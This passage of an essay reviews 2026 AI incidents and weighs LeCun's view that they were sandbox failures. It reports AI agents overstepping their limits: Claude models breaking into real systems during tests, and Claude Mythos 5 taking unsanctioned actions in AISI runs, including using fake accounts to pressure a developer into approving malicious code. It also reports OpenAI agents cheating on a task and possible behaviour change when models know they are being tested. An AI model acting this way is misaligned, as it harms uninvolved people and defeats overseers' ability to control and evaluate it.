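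Anthropic's models were involved in two other sets of incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

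The remaining incident happened during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve data from a simulated network, and in 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In one run, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute says no harm resulted.

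LeCun responded to the year's incidents in an October interview with Fortune, published as Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Constantin's *'I think he's completely deluded'* (2026) quotes him calling the incidents "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, as "leaky and horribly designed".

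This explanation fits the four break-ins well. A model that treats its environment as a simulation and attacks targets there is arguably doing what it was asked, and the error was in the setup. The explanation fits the British tests less well. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so the access wasn't a sandbox failure, and nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive a developer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. OpenAI's agents, which reportedly cheated on a task, weren't doing exactly what they were asked either.

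LeCun may still be right that better engineering would have prevented every incident, but the risk argument also depends on whether companies will do that engineering. He told Fortune that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. If so, that is a reason to expect more incidents, with more capable agents. His explanation also doesn't depend on how a model generates text or what it was trained on, so a poorly secured sandbox would be as dangerous around a JEPA planner.

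Newer Claude models behaved better in replays of the British tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. If it is due to awareness, the improvement may not carry over to real use. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning after the incidents.

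People can also misuse a system that never acts on its own. A model doesn't need long-term plans or a body to give useful instructions to the wrong person. Anthropic's August report worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after the company discovered that one of its filters had a gap for eleven months. Some of the flaws critics describe, if real, also add to the danger from systems that fall short of general intelligence. An agent that makes mistakes it can't notice is a greater hazard once people trust it with a power grid or a hospital's records.
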